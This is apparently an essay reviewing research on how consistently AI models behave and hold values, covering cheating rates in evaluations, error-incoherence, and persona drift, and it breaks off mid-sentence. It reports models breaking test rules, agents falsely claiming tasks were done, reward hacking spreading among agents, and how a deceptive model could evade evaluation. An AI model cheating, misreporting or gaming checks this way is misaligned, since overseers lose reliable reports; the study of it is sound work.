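Cheating rates varied widely across the 20 models. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs and GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1 per cent. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both cheated in 4.1 per cent, and Google's Gemini 4 models in 8.0 to 19.5 per cent. The highest rates were 50.9 per cent for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

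These rates measure the gap between values and conduct only if every model disapproves of cheating, which is doubtful. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, an analysis by Britain's AI Security Institute, covers tests in which models had to find a hidden code by hacking into a simulated system, within set rules. Every model tried to break the rules at least some of the time. When the researchers asked the models about it afterwards, they called their own cheating wrong less than half the time, and often described it as allowed. Some may have misunderstood the rules, in which case they were not acting against a value they held.

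Other models do seem to have known that they might be cheating. AISI found cases in which a model considered in its reasoning whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about prohibited actions before carrying them out. Agents may also misreport what they have done. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes a two-week trial in which agents with access to email and files in several cases told people that a task was complete when it was not.

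### What a single cheating rate can hide

Two agents can have the same overall cheating rate but differ in how consistently they behave. Suppose that each cheats in 20 per cent of its runs across 25 scenarios. One cheats every time in five scenarios and never in the other twenty, so it behaves the same way whenever it meets the same situation. The other cheats in one run out of five in every scenario, so its behaviour is unpredictable in all of them.

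The two patterns can be separated if the results for each scenario are available. Let p be the overall rate and ps the rate in scenario s, with an equal number of runs in each. Then

p(1 − p) = variance of ps across scenarios + average of ps(1 − ps)

The left side is the total variation between runs, which is 0.16 when p is 0.2. All of it comes from differences between scenarios for the first agent, and from differences between repeated runs of the same scenario for the second. Faisal reports that Gray Swan ran each variant of a scenario five times, which gives some information about how much variation comes from each source, though five runs are too few to estimate a rate in any one scenario precisely.

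GPT-6.2 Astra's very low rate of 0.8 per cent puts the total variation below 0.01, so the model must have behaved nearly the same way throughout the test. A very high rate would also imply consistency, but in unwelcome behaviour. Rates in the middle, such as Grok 4.7's, are the most ambiguous.

An agent's situation can change its conduct. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents based on six frontier models. When the record of teammates' work was empty, 33 per cent of agents cheated in the first round. When agents saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94 per cent cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. A model that looks honest when it works alone may therefore cheat readily in a team.

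Like other comparisons across companies, the tracker's ranking cannot separate the effect of capability from that of training, and the seven models with the lowest rates all come from OpenAI and Anthropic. Newer models also cheated less often than older ones from the same company, though their training had changed too. Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1 per cent of runs and Opus 5.5 in 4.1 per cent, while Google's rate fell from 62.8 per cent for Gemini 3.8 Flash to 19.5 per cent or less for the Gemini 4 models. These estimates are imprecise. The confidence interval for Opus 5.5, for example, runs from 1.2 to 7.8 per cent.

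In its own tests, AISI found no clear trend in either direction between capability and attempted cheating. It concluded that the details of training, including alignment training, substantially shape this behaviour. It also warned that the same rate of cheating could do more damage in a more capable model, which may find methods that are harder to detect.

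## How randomness in errors changes with size and longer reasoning

An agent may cheat in one run of a scenario and behave well in the next, even though the situation is the same. Sohl-Dickstein (2023) proposed that such inconsistency becomes more typical as agents become more intelligent. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) tested a version of this idea on language models in *The Hot Mess of AI*. If the idea holds, it seems to count against the claim that coherent values emerge as models grow. But the experiments measured the kinds of mistakes models make, mostly on science and coding problems, and only a small part concerned values.

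### The hot mess hypothesis

A familiar argument about AI risk involves a very capable system with a slightly wrong goal. In the standard example, a paperclip company tells an AI to make as many paperclips as possible, and the AI overthrows governments to do so. Sohl-Dickstein pointed out that such a system must be not only intelligent but also "supercoherent", meaning that it pursues one goal far more consistently than any person or institution does. People are apparently the most intelligent animals, yet they hold conflicting goals, change them and sabotage their own plans. The hot mess hypothesis is that more intelligent agents generally tend to behave less coherently.

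Sohl-Dickstein tested this with a small survey of scientists. Four volunteers compiled a list of 60 entries, covering machine-learning models, non-human organisms, well-known people and institutions. Five people ranked the entries by intelligence and six others ranked them by coherence. Sohl-Dickstein did not tell either group the hypothesis. Among living creatures, organisations and machine-learning models alike, entries ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent.

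Sohl-Dickstein calls this a pilot experiment, and it is weak evidence. The raters largely agreed about intelligence but often disagreed about coherence, perhaps because the question described coherence in several ways. These included how well a single fixed goal explains an entity's behaviour and how far the entity avoids undermining itself. The two can differ, since a large company can pursue dozens of goals without undermining itself. Raters may also have mistaken complexity for incoherence. Sohl-Dickstein notes that a crow may be as coherent as a sea anemone, but people understand fewer of its actions.

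Less coherence would not necessarily make an agent less effective either. Sohl-Dickstein suggests that an agent's effectiveness is roughly its capability multiplied by the fraction of that capability it applies coherently. If capability triples while that fraction halves, effectiveness still rises by 50 per cent.

### Bias, variance and error-incoherence

Hägele and colleagues replaced the raters' opinions with a quantity they could compute. A kitchen scale that always reads 20 grams too high has a bias. A scale that is right on average but gives a different reading each time has variance. If error means the average squared distance from the right answer, the two parts add up to the whole:

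error = bias² + variance

Error-incoherence is the share that comes from variance:

error-incoherence = variance / error

The share of a model's error that comes from randomness is 0 when the model makes the same mistake on every attempt, and 1 when its attempts vary but are right on average.

Suppose model A has a squared bias of 0.30 and a variance of 0.10, so its error is 0.40 and its error-incoherence is 25 per cent. Model B has a squared bias of 0.02 and a variance of 0.08, so its error is 0.10 and its error-incoherence is 80 per cent. Model B has a quarter of model A's error and varies less between attempts, but its error-incoherence is much higher.

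Value consistency depends on how much a model's answers vary, not on what share of its error comes from that variation. By that standard, model B is more consistent. Error-incoherence can therefore rise without consistency falling.

The measure also behaves oddly when an item has only two outcomes, such as a software test that a program either passes or fails. If a model passes with probability p, its average result falls short of a pass by 1 − p, so its squared bias is (1 − p)². Its variance is p(1 − p). The two add up to 1 − p, which gives

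error-incoherence = p(1 − p) / (1 − p) = p

On a single test, a model's error-incoherence score equals its pass rate, so a better model is automatically more error-incoherent. A model that passes half the time scores 50 per cent, and one that passes nine times out of ten scores 90 per cent. Over many tests, the score is an average of the pass rates, with more weight on the tests the model fails more often. A model that eliminated its occasional failures but still failed some tests every time would score 0.

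For multiple-choice questions, Hägele and colleagues mainly used a related formula that compares probability distributions. They report much the same results with both formulas.

### Longer reasoning and more scattered errors

The main experiments used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of Qwen3. The models answered graduate-level science questions from GPQA, knowledge questions from MMLU, and questions about AI safety. They also worked as agents on SWE-bench, a set of 500 software repairs that unit tests can check. Hägele and colleagues collected 30 attempts at each item. On GPQA and MMLU, they used ten different sets of worked examples in the prompt and collected three attempts with each set, so the variance there includes sensitivity to the examples.

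Hägele and colleagues then sorted the items by how long the models reasoned, or by how many actions the agents took. Error-incoherence rose with length for every model and on every kind of task, a result they call their most robust finding.

Difficulty could explain why errors become more random as reasoning gets longer, because models reason longer on harder questions and get more of them wrong. Some critics consider the result trivial because harder problems naturally bring more random mistakes. This overstates the case, because failing more often on a pass–fail item lowers error-incoherence, and a hard question that invites a common misconception can produce the same wrong answer every time.

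Hägele and colleagues anticipated the problem, so they also compared attempts at the same question. They split the attempts at each GPQA question into those with more reasoning than the median and those with less. The two halves were about equally accurate, but error-incoherence was much higher in the longer half. They found the same pattern on SWE-bench when they split the attempts by number of actions.

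This rules out differences in difficulty between questions as the explanation, but it does not show that longer thinking causes the scatter. A question may have one answer that a short argument can support and several others that need a long one. Short attempts would then agree with each other while long ones varied, whichever model was answering. An attempt may also grow long because the model has hit a contradiction and is trying one idea after another. The researchers measured the length of each attempt rather than assigning it, so the results fit either explanation.

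### Thinking longer and having a larger budget

Developers also let users set a reasoning budget, which controls how much a model may think before it answers. The two OpenAI models had low, medium and high settings, and Sonnet 4 had limits from about 1,000 to 16,000 tokens. On GPQA, larger budgets made the models more accurate and slightly reduced error-incoherence in all but Sonnet 4.

This is compatible with the finding about length. An unusually long attempt is often a sign of trouble, while a larger reasoning budget gives the model more room to recover from it. Similarly, a student who spends longer than usual on one exam question is probably stuck and may give an answer that is close to a guess, but if the whole class gets another hour, students can check their work and correct slips.

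Hägele and colleagues suspect that larger reasoning budgets help because models can backtrack and correct themselves, which is plausible but unconfirmed. To test this, they counted how often "Wait" appeared in Qwen3's reasoning. Its frequency had no clear relationship with error-incoherence on GPQA, and on MMLU more frequent use went with higher error-incoherence.

Averaging several attempts reduces variance more reliably. The researchers collected 320 answers from o4-mini to every GPQA question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, and bias stayed the same. For model B in the earlier example, averaging eight attempts would cut the variance from 0.08 to 0.01 and error-incoherence from 80 to 33 per cent. However, averaging cannot correct an action that an agent has taken and can't undo, such as deleting a file, and it does not help a model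 that is consistently wrong.

Distinguishing reasoning length from reasoning budget resolves most of the apparent conflict with studies in which reasoning improved value consistency. Most of the models that Ajayi and colleagues tested with and without reasoning ranked improved options more consistently with it, and reasoning models did best when Wu and colleagues asked models to judge their own writing. Turning reasoning on is closer to granting a larger budget than to observing a model reason for unusually long. These tests also count how often a model is inconsistent, whereas error-incoherence measures the share of its error that is random, so a model can be inconsistent less often even as that share rises.

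*How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, 2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 100 moral scenarios with reasoning off or minimal, and again with it on. Ten of the scenarios came in three versions that varied demographic details such as nationality, religion or age. With reasoning on, the number of these scenarios that received conflicting verdicts fell from three to one for DeepSeek-V3.1 and from two to one for GPT-5.5. No model became less consistent on this test. Ten other scenarios came in two wordings. In each mode, every model gave the same verdict on both wordings for at least nine of the ten. Claude and DeepSeek each went from ten matches to nine with reasoning on.

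These changes are too small to show a trend, since each depends on one or two scenarios. "Reasoning on" also meant very different things for different models, as the average amount of reasoning ranged about eightyfold, from 33 tokens in Claude to 2,639 in Alibaba's Qwen3.5. Madur's repeated attempts are better evidence about randomness. Each model answered every scenario three times in each mode, and its verdict varied on no more than 7 of the 100 scenarios. Moral verdicts from recent models can therefore be quite stable between attempts, although three of the five models ran at temperature 0, which suppresses random variation.

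### Larger models and the hardest questions

Hägele and colleagues grouped the MMLU questions by how long Qwen3 32B reasoned about them, then compared Qwen3 models of different sizes within each group. Bias fell with size at about the same rate in every group. Variance fell quickly on the easy questions but slowly on the hard ones. Error-incoherence therefore fell with size on easy questions and rose on the hardest. The pattern on GPQA was similar.

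On the hardest questions, part of the rise in error-incoherence is to be expected as models improve. Suppose a small model nearly always gives the same wrong answer, while a large one gives that answer half the time and the right answer the other half. The large model is more accurate, but its error-incoherence is 50 per cent, compared with near 0 for the small model.

The trend is also noisy. Hägele and colleagues repeated the test with Google's Gemma 3 and Meta's Llama 3, and on the hardest MMLU questions error-incoherence tended to rise with size in Gemma but not in Llama. The critical essay *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* points out that Gemma's error-incoherence fell with size in four of the five question groups and rose only slightly in the hardest. It also attributes the upward slopes for Qwen3 to noise. Distillation of the smaller Qwen3 models complicates the comparison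 too. Choosing the hard questions by the largest model's own reasoning length may distort it slightly further, since this selects questions on which that model in particular got stuck.

In the paper's abstract, Hägele and colleagues stress that larger models were more incoherent "in several settings", an emphasis the essay calls selective. Their revised summary instead describes an inconsistent relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence. This description is fairer and still supports their narrower point that increasing a model's size does not reliably make its errors more systematic. The inconsistent relationship does not show that larger models vary more, because both bias and variance generally fall as models grow.

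Results for newer models are also mixed. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Each model attempted every task five times, in one set of research tasks and one set of simulated customer service tasks. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models can approach a task in more ways. Models with reasoning were generally more reliable than those without.

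Their measure of consistency is not error-incoherence. If a model succeeds at a task with probability p, its consistency on the task is

(2p − 1)²

This consistency score is 1 if the model always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. When a model improves from 10 to 50 per cent success, its score falls from 0.64 to 0, so small models may score higher partly because they fail reliably. At 90 per cent success, the score is back to 0.64, but error-incoherence on the same pass–fail task would be 90 per cent, so the same agent can look fairly dependable or extremely incoherent depending on the formula.

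Rabanser and colleagues say they did not evaluate value alignment, but they did check whether agents obeyed the rules in the customer service tasks, such as verifying a customer's identity before acting. Recent frontier models broke these rules markedly less often, though their overall consistency from run to run had improved little, so following rules and repeating the same result appear to be separate abilities.

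### Training a small model to pursue a goal

Randomness in errors rose most clearly with size in an artificial task without language. Hägele and colleagues wanted to know whether a model, as it grows, first learns the right goal or first becomes good at pursuing whatever goal it has. They trained small networks, with about 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate a program that searches for the lowest point of a mathematical function.

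The function has the form

f(x) = ½ (x − b)ᵀ A (x − b)

where x is a position in four dimensions, b is the lowest point, and A is a grid of numbers that fixes the shape of the slopes. The researchers chose A so that the function resembles a valley that is steep in some directions and nearly flat in others. The program took small steps of fixed length downhill from 20,000 starting points, and the networks learned to predict each next step. In the test, each network had to make the descent alone for 2,048 steps, starting each step from wherever its last one had left it.

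Larger networks followed the program's path for longer. Their bias fell much faster than their variance, so their error-incoherence rose with size. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the networks learned the correct goal faster than they learned to pursue it reliably. If the same were true of advanced AI, its failures would come more from pursuing the right goal unreliably than from having a different goal.

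The experiment does not support that comparison very well. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objects that the small networks' bias came from lack of ability, since they lost the path and stalled rather than heading competently towards another destination. The networks also made no random choices during the test, so their variance must come from differences between starting points, whereas the variance in the language model tests came from repeated attempts at the same item.

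### The questions about safety

Only the safety questions in *The Hot Mess of AI* bear directly on values, such as whether a model wants to avoid being shut down or would accept a change to its training objective. Each question has an answer labelled as aligned, and bias is the average distance from that answer. Error-incoherence rose with reasoning length on these questions too. When asked about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 switched between the two options on almost every attempt, though the researchers chose this example because its variance was among the highest in the set.

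An appendix details the results for the multiple-choice versions only where there was a noticeable trend, and describes some of them as noisy, so it is hard to tell how general the pattern is. For open-ended versions, the researchers used an OpenAI model to turn each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then measured how widely the answers were spread. With few exceptions, the spread grew with the length of the reasoning. But two answers can express the same value with different examples or explanations, so a wider spread need not mean a change of values.

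These results offer almost no evidence on whether capability makes models' values more consistent. The comparisons across sizes of Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 used only MMLU and GPQA, which test knowledge. The critical essay claims that error-incoherence mostly stayed level or fell with size, but notes one exception in which Claude Opus 4 had higher error-incoherence than the smaller Sonnet 4 on multiple-choice questions about a survival instinct. That exception rests on two models' descriptions of themselves, and their multiple-choice answers may not predict what they would do.

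### The dispute over the forecast

In ordinary speech, an incoherent agent is confused or works against itself, but error-incoherence can be high in an agent that almost never fails. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* gives the example of a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Nearly all of its tiny error comes from variance, but it could still pursue a harmful goal competently. A broken model that gives the same answer to every question counts as perfectly coherent on this measure.

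One of the researchers replied to the essay, agreeing that the word had caused confusion and suggesting "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more exact name. The researcher also acknowledged that they had not studied other kinds of coherence, such as whether the errors within a single long task are related. They then changed the terminology. An earlier abstract of *The Hot Mess of AI* says that models become more "incoherent" as they reason, while the revised abstract says that the models' failures become more incoherent. This corrects the most misleading part of the presentation, but the measure stays the same.

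The disagreement about the future is harder to settle. Hägele and colleagues expect the failures of advanced AI to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a goal that nobody trained into it. In their example, an AI intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down. Their original summary called their results evidence for this view, and after the criticism they changed the wording to "a piece of evidence".

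They argue partly from theory. A language model produces text one step at a time, and only a vanishingly small fraction of the systems that move from state to state in this way steadily optimise a fixed goal. The essay answers that the same is true of systems that write grammatical English, yet developers successfully train models to do it. Hägele and colleagues accept that training can instil such properties, and claim only that it takes considerable effort. But then their argument gives no reason to think that training a model to pursue a goal steadily is harder than training it to do anything else, and developers are working hard to build agents that complete long tasks.

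The empirical part of the case assumes that trends in today's models will continue. Researchers have successfully extrapolated some trends, such as the fall in training error as models grow. But extrapolation requires a stable trend, and the relationship between size and error-incoherence varies between experiments. The effect of reasoning length is more regular, but nobody has shown that it holds for models far more capable than Sonnet 4.

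A deceptive model would also go undetected in these tests. If it behaved well whenever it recognised an evaluation, its few visible errors could be random, and it would score as highly incoherent. Elsewhere, it would aim at the same unwanted outcome each time, so its harmful behaviour would count as bias, but only if researchers measured it there. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that they can measure bias and variance rigorously only when a task has a well-defined target, which limits what they can say about hidden or open-ended goals.

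They also identify a case in which their forecast would reverse. Bias can arise because a model misses the objective its developers trained it on, or because the developers trained it on the wrong objective. Greater capability should reduce variance and the first kind of bias, but it cannot correct a badly chosen objective. If a model was rewarded for passing software tests by any means, a more capable version might cheat more reliably. Almost all of its remaining error would then be bias, so its error-incoherence would be close to zero.

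## How stable a persona is over long conversations

In a long conversation, each reply becomes part of what the model reads next, and its persona may change. Repeating a question thirty times doesn't test for this, because every attempt starts from the same text. Brief changes of setting shift some of a model's choices, and longer conversations can also change its manner and how it describes itself. The evidence is divided on whether larger models change more.

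### How earlier text outweighs an instruction

Developers often assign a role in a system prompt, an instruction that the model reads before the conversation begins. The instruction stays in place throughout, but the text that follows also influences the model's output. To produce each token, the model weighs the tokens before it through a mechanism called attention, and the weights add up to a fixed total. If a model spread its attention evenly, a 300-token system prompt would receive 30 per cent of it after 1,000 tokens and 0.5 per cent after 60,000. Real models spread attention unevenly and can keep giving an instruction extra weight, but they still have to divide the total among more tokens as the conversation grows.

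This explanation is known as attention decay. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work by Li and colleagues in which models drifted from their instructions within eight rounds. In the paper's own experiment, four recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, played students with ADHD in 1,200 conversations of 28 turns. Repeating the whole role description at intervals reduced the rate of drift by 35 to 38 per cent, and a two-sentence reminder reduced it by 22 to 27 per cent. Neither gave the models new information, so they evidently still had the description but gave it too little weight. In a third method, another model compared the student's recent behaviour with its early behaviour and wrote specific corrections, which reduced drift by 87 per cent. No method removed drift completely, though each reminder applied only to the next reply.

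The default assistant persona comes from training, so a long conversation cannot dilute it in the same way. But pretraining teaches a model to continue a text consistently with what came before. If the assistant has confided in the user and expressed strong opinions in earlier turns, the most likely continuation is that it keeps doing so.

### Losing a role and leaving the default

Persona drift can mean two nearly opposite things. A model told to play a vampire may begin to sound like an ordinary assistant, in which case the assigned role was fragile but the values the developer trained may be robust. Drift can also mean that a model acting as an ordinary assistant begins to sound like something else, and so has departed from the character it was trained to have.

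Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Personas?*, studied the first kind. Seven models played eight fictional characters, including a vampire and the computer HAL 9000, in conversations of more than 100 rounds. The user interviewed the character in some conversations and asked for ordinary help, such as a recipe or a travel plan, in others. The researchers cut each conversation at ten points and asked the model separate test questions at each.

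The roles faded in both kinds of conversation, and faster when the user wanted practical help. On a personality questionnaire, the models' answers moved away from the character's profile and towards the answers they gave with no role at all. The models complied with harmful requests more often than usual when they began playing a character, but their refusal rate moved back towards its usual level as the conversation went on. Fading makes role-play less convincing, but the return of the models' trained refusals is reassuring. The seven models include a small and a large version from each of three families, but the main results average over all seven, so they don't show how fading varies with size.

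A persona can also change without a change in the model's values. In *Stable Personas*, Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026) gave seven models roles with different degrees of ADHD and had them talk for 18 turns. The models rated their own symptoms on a 36-point scale, and other models rated the symptoms that showed in the conversation. Between turns 6 and 18, self-ratings for the strongest version of the role changed by 0.2 points, while the other models' ratings fell by 3.5. A model's behavior can therefore change while its description of itself stays nearly the same.

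The stable self-ratings are not very surprising, since the prompt described much the same symptoms as the questionnaire. The fall in observers' ratings had no obvious relation to capability. Ratings fell most for GPT-5.1 (5.5 points), nearly as much for the older Llama 3.3 70B (4.8), and much less for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (1.6). None of this shows a change in values, because distractible and attentive students can have the same values.

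### Rank-order and ipsative stability

*Stick to your Role!* (Kovač, Portelas and colleagues, 2024), an early study, measured values directly by giving 21 models a 40-item questionnaire that psychologists use to score ten values, such as benevolence, tradition and power. Each model first had a short conversation about grammar, a joke, a poem, history or chess, with a second copy of the model playing the user. None of these topics should affect anybody's values.

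The researchers borrowed two measures from psychology. Rank-order stability measures whether simulated people keep their positions relative to one another. If Gandalf scores higher on benevolence than another character after talking about chess, he should also score higher after telling a joke. Ipsative stability measures whether one individual keeps the same priorities. If Gandalf puts benevolence above power in one conversation, he should do so in the next. Both are correlations, where 1 means the two orders are identical and 0 means they are unrelated.

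Ipsative stability can be high while rank-order stability is near zero. This would happen if, after a long conversation, every character scored about 5 for benevolence and 2 for power, with small random differences. Each character's priorities would be steady, but the order of the characters on benevolence would now be mostly luck.

Mixtral 8x7B Instruct kept fictional characters in the most stable order of any model tested, but its rank-order stability still fell from 0.42 to about 0.16 as the conversation grew from 3 messages to 43. Its ipsative stability hardly changed. The characters had converged on a similar set of values. Kovač and colleagues suspect this happens because post-training aims at a single kind of assistant.

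For comparison, rank-order stability in people was 0.66 between the ages of 20 and 28. No model matched this when playing characters, even though eight years should change a person more than a conversation about chess changes a model.

The evidence on size was mixed. Larger Qwen models were more stable, but their developer had also trained them on more text, from 2.2 trillion tokens for the smallest to 3 trillion for the largest. The three sizes of Llama 2 had the same amount of training text, and nearly all their scores were low. Kovač and colleagues drew no strong conclusion about size. They also tested longer conversations on only a few models, and measured the fall in rank-order stability only in Mixtral.

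### The nine-model study

Choi, Hong and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Examining Identity Drift in Conversations of LLM Agents* that larger models drift more. For each of nine models, they ran 20 conversations in which two copies of the model, with no assigned persona, discussed 36 personal themes such as friendship, regret and death. After the 12th, 24th and 36th themes, they gave the models 14 questionnaires, which produced 40 scores for personality, relationships, motivation and emotion.

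They counted a score as retained if statistical tests found no significant change between the three points. The table adds up their results.

| Model | Scores retained, out of 40 |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 6 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 7 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 27 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 19 |
| Qwen2 7B | 20 |
| Qwen2 72B | 16 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7 |
| GPT-4o | 5 |

In all three families with known sizes, the smallest model retained the most scores. In Llama, however, most of the difference is between the models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, and the largest model did no worse than the middle one. The differences in the other two families are smaller, and Choi and colleagues did not test statistically whether size made a difference.

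The label "retained" is also misleading, because it means only that no significant change was found. As with the changes between deployment contexts, noise makes a real shift harder to detect, so small models may seem to keep their identity better only because their answers are noisier. The count also doesn't measure how far any score moved. The first questionnaires came after 12 themes, so a model that changed immediately and then stayed the same would count as stable.

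The conversations also differed by model size. The small models often replied that they were an AI and had no such experiences, while the large ones invented memories, regrets and relationships, which became part of the text they read before answering the questionnaires. Choi and colleagues think this caused the drift, which is plausible. If so, the test partly measures how readily a model invents answers to personal questions, since a small model that keeps declining adds no invented details that could cause it to drift.

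The design also cannot separate the effect of a conversation's length from the influence of the partner. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) compared the wording of replies in 20-turn debates between models. When a model debated a copy of itself, its replies settled into a style characteristic of that model. When it debated a different model, its style moved towards its partner's. Claude Haiku strongly influenced other models' styles and changed little itself, while the small GPT-4.1 nano was easily influenced. Two copies of a model may therefore amplify its habits in a way that a human user would not.

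### The Assistant Axis

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for the default persona in a network's internal activity instead of its questionnaire answers. They studied Gemma 2 27B, Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. For each of 275 roles, such as editor, jester and oracle, they combined five system prompts with 240 questions to get 1,200 responses. A judge model removed responses that did not express the role. The researchers averaged the network's activity over the rest, which gave one long list of numbers, or vector, for each role. They did the same for responses in which the model answered as itself. The Assistant Axis is the difference:

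v = average activity as the Assistant − average of the role vectors

A reply's position on the axis is its projection onto v, which measures how far the activity points in that direction. A high value means the reply resembles the default Assistant's. The axis also closely matched the main way the roles differed, a scale with ghosts and bards at one end and consultants and reviewers at the other.

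Moving a model along the axis changed its behaviour. When told to act as an economist, Qwen normally still identified itself as a language model. When the researchers steered it away from the Assistant, it said it had been born in São Paulo.

Lu and colleagues studied drift by having other models play the user in four kinds of conversation: coding, writing, therapy-like talks and philosophical discussions about AI. They generated 100 conversations of each kind, with up to 15 turns per conversation. The models being studied stayed near the Assistant end of the axis when helping with code or writing, but moved well away from it when a user disclosed emotional distress or pressed them about their own consciousness. All three followed this pattern, whichever model played the user.

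Much of this drift was a response to the current message rather than a gradual slide. The content of the latest user message explained 53 to 77 per cent of the variation in where the reply fell on the axis. The models could also move back. In one conversation, Qwen took on the role of a broker in insider information and answered unethical requests. After the user asked for several ordinary explanations, it returned to the Assistant range and refused the next harmful request in half of the attempts.

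Distance from the Assistant persona is not harmful in itself. Models playing an angel and a demon were about equally far from it, but the demon gave more harmful answers. Across many roles, models further from the Assistant were more likely to answer a harmful question on the next turn, with moderate correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. In some longer conversations, the drift clearly affected behavior that people would connect with values. Qwen encouraged a user's growing delusion about an awakened AI, even after the user mentioned that relatives were worried.

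### Holding a model near its default

Lu and colleagues propose a remedy called activation capping, which limits how far a model can move from the Assistant. At chosen layers of the network, the software replaces the activity h with

h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

where ⟨h, v⟩ is the position on the axis, with v scaled to length 1, and τ is the lowest position allowed. If τ is 5 and the position is 3, the bracketed difference is −2, so the software adds 2v and the position becomes 5. If the position is already 7, nothing changes.

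The researchers set τ near the Assistant's typical position and applied the cap to eight of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. The cap reduced harmful responses to prompts that assigned a dangerous role by nearly 60 per cent, with no overall loss on four benchmarks. In the conversation about the awakened AI, the capped Qwen expressed more doubt and stopped encouraging the delusion.

The method requires access to the network's internals and a separate search for good settings in each model, and some settings reduced general performance. Lu and colleagues chose the best setting on the same tests they used to report its success, so their figures may slightly overstate how well it works. The benchmarks covered following instructions, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence, but not fiction. Requests for a particular authorial voice were among the messages that moved models away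 from the Assistant, so the method might make models worse at writing fiction in ways these benchmarks would not detect.

The study offers little evidence about capability. Its three models come from different companies, none was at the frontier, and all ran without reasoning.

### Drift in long coding sessions

Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *CONTEXTECHO*, tested many more models in much longer sessions. They used a real record of a programmer working with Anthropic's Claude Code, which ran to 1,242 user turns and 9,643 agent steps. At 12 points they copied the session and, in the copy, asked a model a personal question, such as what its favourite programming language was. They then discarded the copy so that no question could influence a later one.

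A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 3. An answer that disclaimed personal preferences, as a cautious assistant might, scored 3, while one that warmly declared a love of Python scored 0. As a control, the researchers asked the same questions after meaningless filler text of the same length. The drift gap is

gap = score after filler − score after the real session

A positive gap means the real session made the model sound less like the standard assistant. Of 23 models from ten organisations, 17 had a gap of at least 0.30. Neither the model's family nor whether it was a reasoning model predicted the size of the gap. The table shows the families with models of more than one size.

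| Developer | Drift gap, from smaller to larger model |
|---|---|
| Mistral | Small 0.27, Medium 0.47, Large 0.50 |
| Cohere | Command R7B −0.15, Command A 0.47 |
| Alibaba | Qwen3 Next 80B 0.30, Qwen3 235B 0.40 |
| NVIDIA | Nemotron Nano 30B 0.33, Super 49B 0.25, Super 120B 0.83 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Flash 0.43, Pro 0.38 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5-mini 0.65, GPT-5 0.28 |
| Anthropic | Haiku 4.5 0.83, Sonnet 4.5 0.63, Opus 4.1 −0.05 |

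The gap grows with model size in three families, shrinks in three, and does neither in NVIDIA's. Comparing models within a family gives better evidence against a general trend than comparing unrelated models. But models within a family also differ in training, and Opus 4.1 is from an older generation than the other two Claude models.

A small gap can also mean that a model's score was low even after filler. Opus 4.1 scored 0.88 after filler and 0.93 after the real session. Haiku 4.5 scored 2.23 after filler and 1.40 after the real session, so it drifted more but still sounded more like the standard assistant than Opus did.

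These results seem to conflict with Lu and colleagues' finding that coding keeps a model close to its default persona, but the two studies measured different replies. Lu and colleagues measured replies to coding requests, whereas Ding and colleagues interrupted the work to ask something personal. A model may stay in its usual role while fixing a bug and still answer a personal question in the relaxed tone of a long collaboration.

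Ding and colleagues extended the work to 57 sessions. The change was present at their first measurement and, if anything, shrank slightly afterwards. Shuffled sessions and sessions from unrelated projects had similar effects. Summarising earlier work to save space, as coding agents do in long sessions, hardly affected the change. The cause therefore seems to be exposure to this kind of text, and length matters less than the word "drift" suggests.

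The size of the effect depends on who judges it. For Claude Sonnet 5, the main judge found an average gap of 0.17 across the 57 sessions, but the other judges disagreed even about its direction, and the combined figure was about 1 per cent of the scale. The judges agreed more on which models changed most. In tests of newer models in September 2026, the gap was 1.20 for Claude Opus 5, 0.16 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 0.01 for GPT-6. Differences in capability do not easily explain such a spread among strong models.

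A short reminder that the model was an AI assistant without aesthetic preferences brought most models back to near the top of the scale, though this is close to telling the model the answers that score 3. Unrelated exchanges with the same structure also raised scores, by about half a point on average. Sonnet 4.5 averaged 3.00 when the reminder was a recent message, but 2.57 when similar identity content was in the system prompt, which fits the idea that recent text outweighs earlier instructions.

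None of these scores shows that a model's values changed. The model's answers to questions about its identity, such as whether it was a person, still scored near the top of the scale. The test mainly detects a more personal way of speaking, and a model that says it likes Python may be as honest and careful as before.

### Changes inside larger models

In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) give more direct evidence that model size matters. They asked Gemma 3 models yes-or-no questions and recorded the network's activity as it processed each possible answer. Using general questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, they found a direction in this activity that separated true answers from false ones, then tested whether it still did so after a conversation.

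Their score adds up, over all the questions, how much further the true answer lies in the "factual" direction than the false one:

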